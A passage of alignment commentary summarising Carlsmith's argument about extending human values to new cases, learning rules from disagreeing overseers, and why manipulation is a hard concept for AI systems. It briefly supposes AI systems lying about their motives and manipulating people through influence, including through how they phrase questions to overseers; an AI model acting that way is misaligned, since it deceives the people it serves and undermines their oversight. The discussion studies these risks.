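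There may be no objectively correct way to extend values to new cases. Carlsmith's example is whether to use pigs in medical experiments. People with the same values could answer differently, and past practice may not favour one answer over another. We may still care a great deal that an AI reasons as we would, even if we can't say exactly how we reason. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy. He expects advanced systems to be able to do this and worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

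If two managers would give different answers about the same case, the rule the assistant learns depends on which one it asked. This is a problem for KWIK learning, which needs one hypothesis on the list to be correct. The problem didn't arise in the psychological experiments on induction because the questions were about bones and diseases, which an animal either has or doesn't have.

Carlsmith doesn't think this makes all of alignment a philosophical problem. It takes no subtle analysis to see that killing people or lying about one's motives is wrong, and he considers those failures the most dangerous. Many borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline. If we value life, we don't need to worry much about whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive. In other cases, a system that is unsure can ask.

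He makes an exception for manipulation. Advanced systems will influence people constantly, and the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear even between humans. A system will have to extend the concept of manipulation to forms of influence that people don't understand. Asking for guidance is less useful here than elsewhere, because how the system phrases the question may influence the answer.
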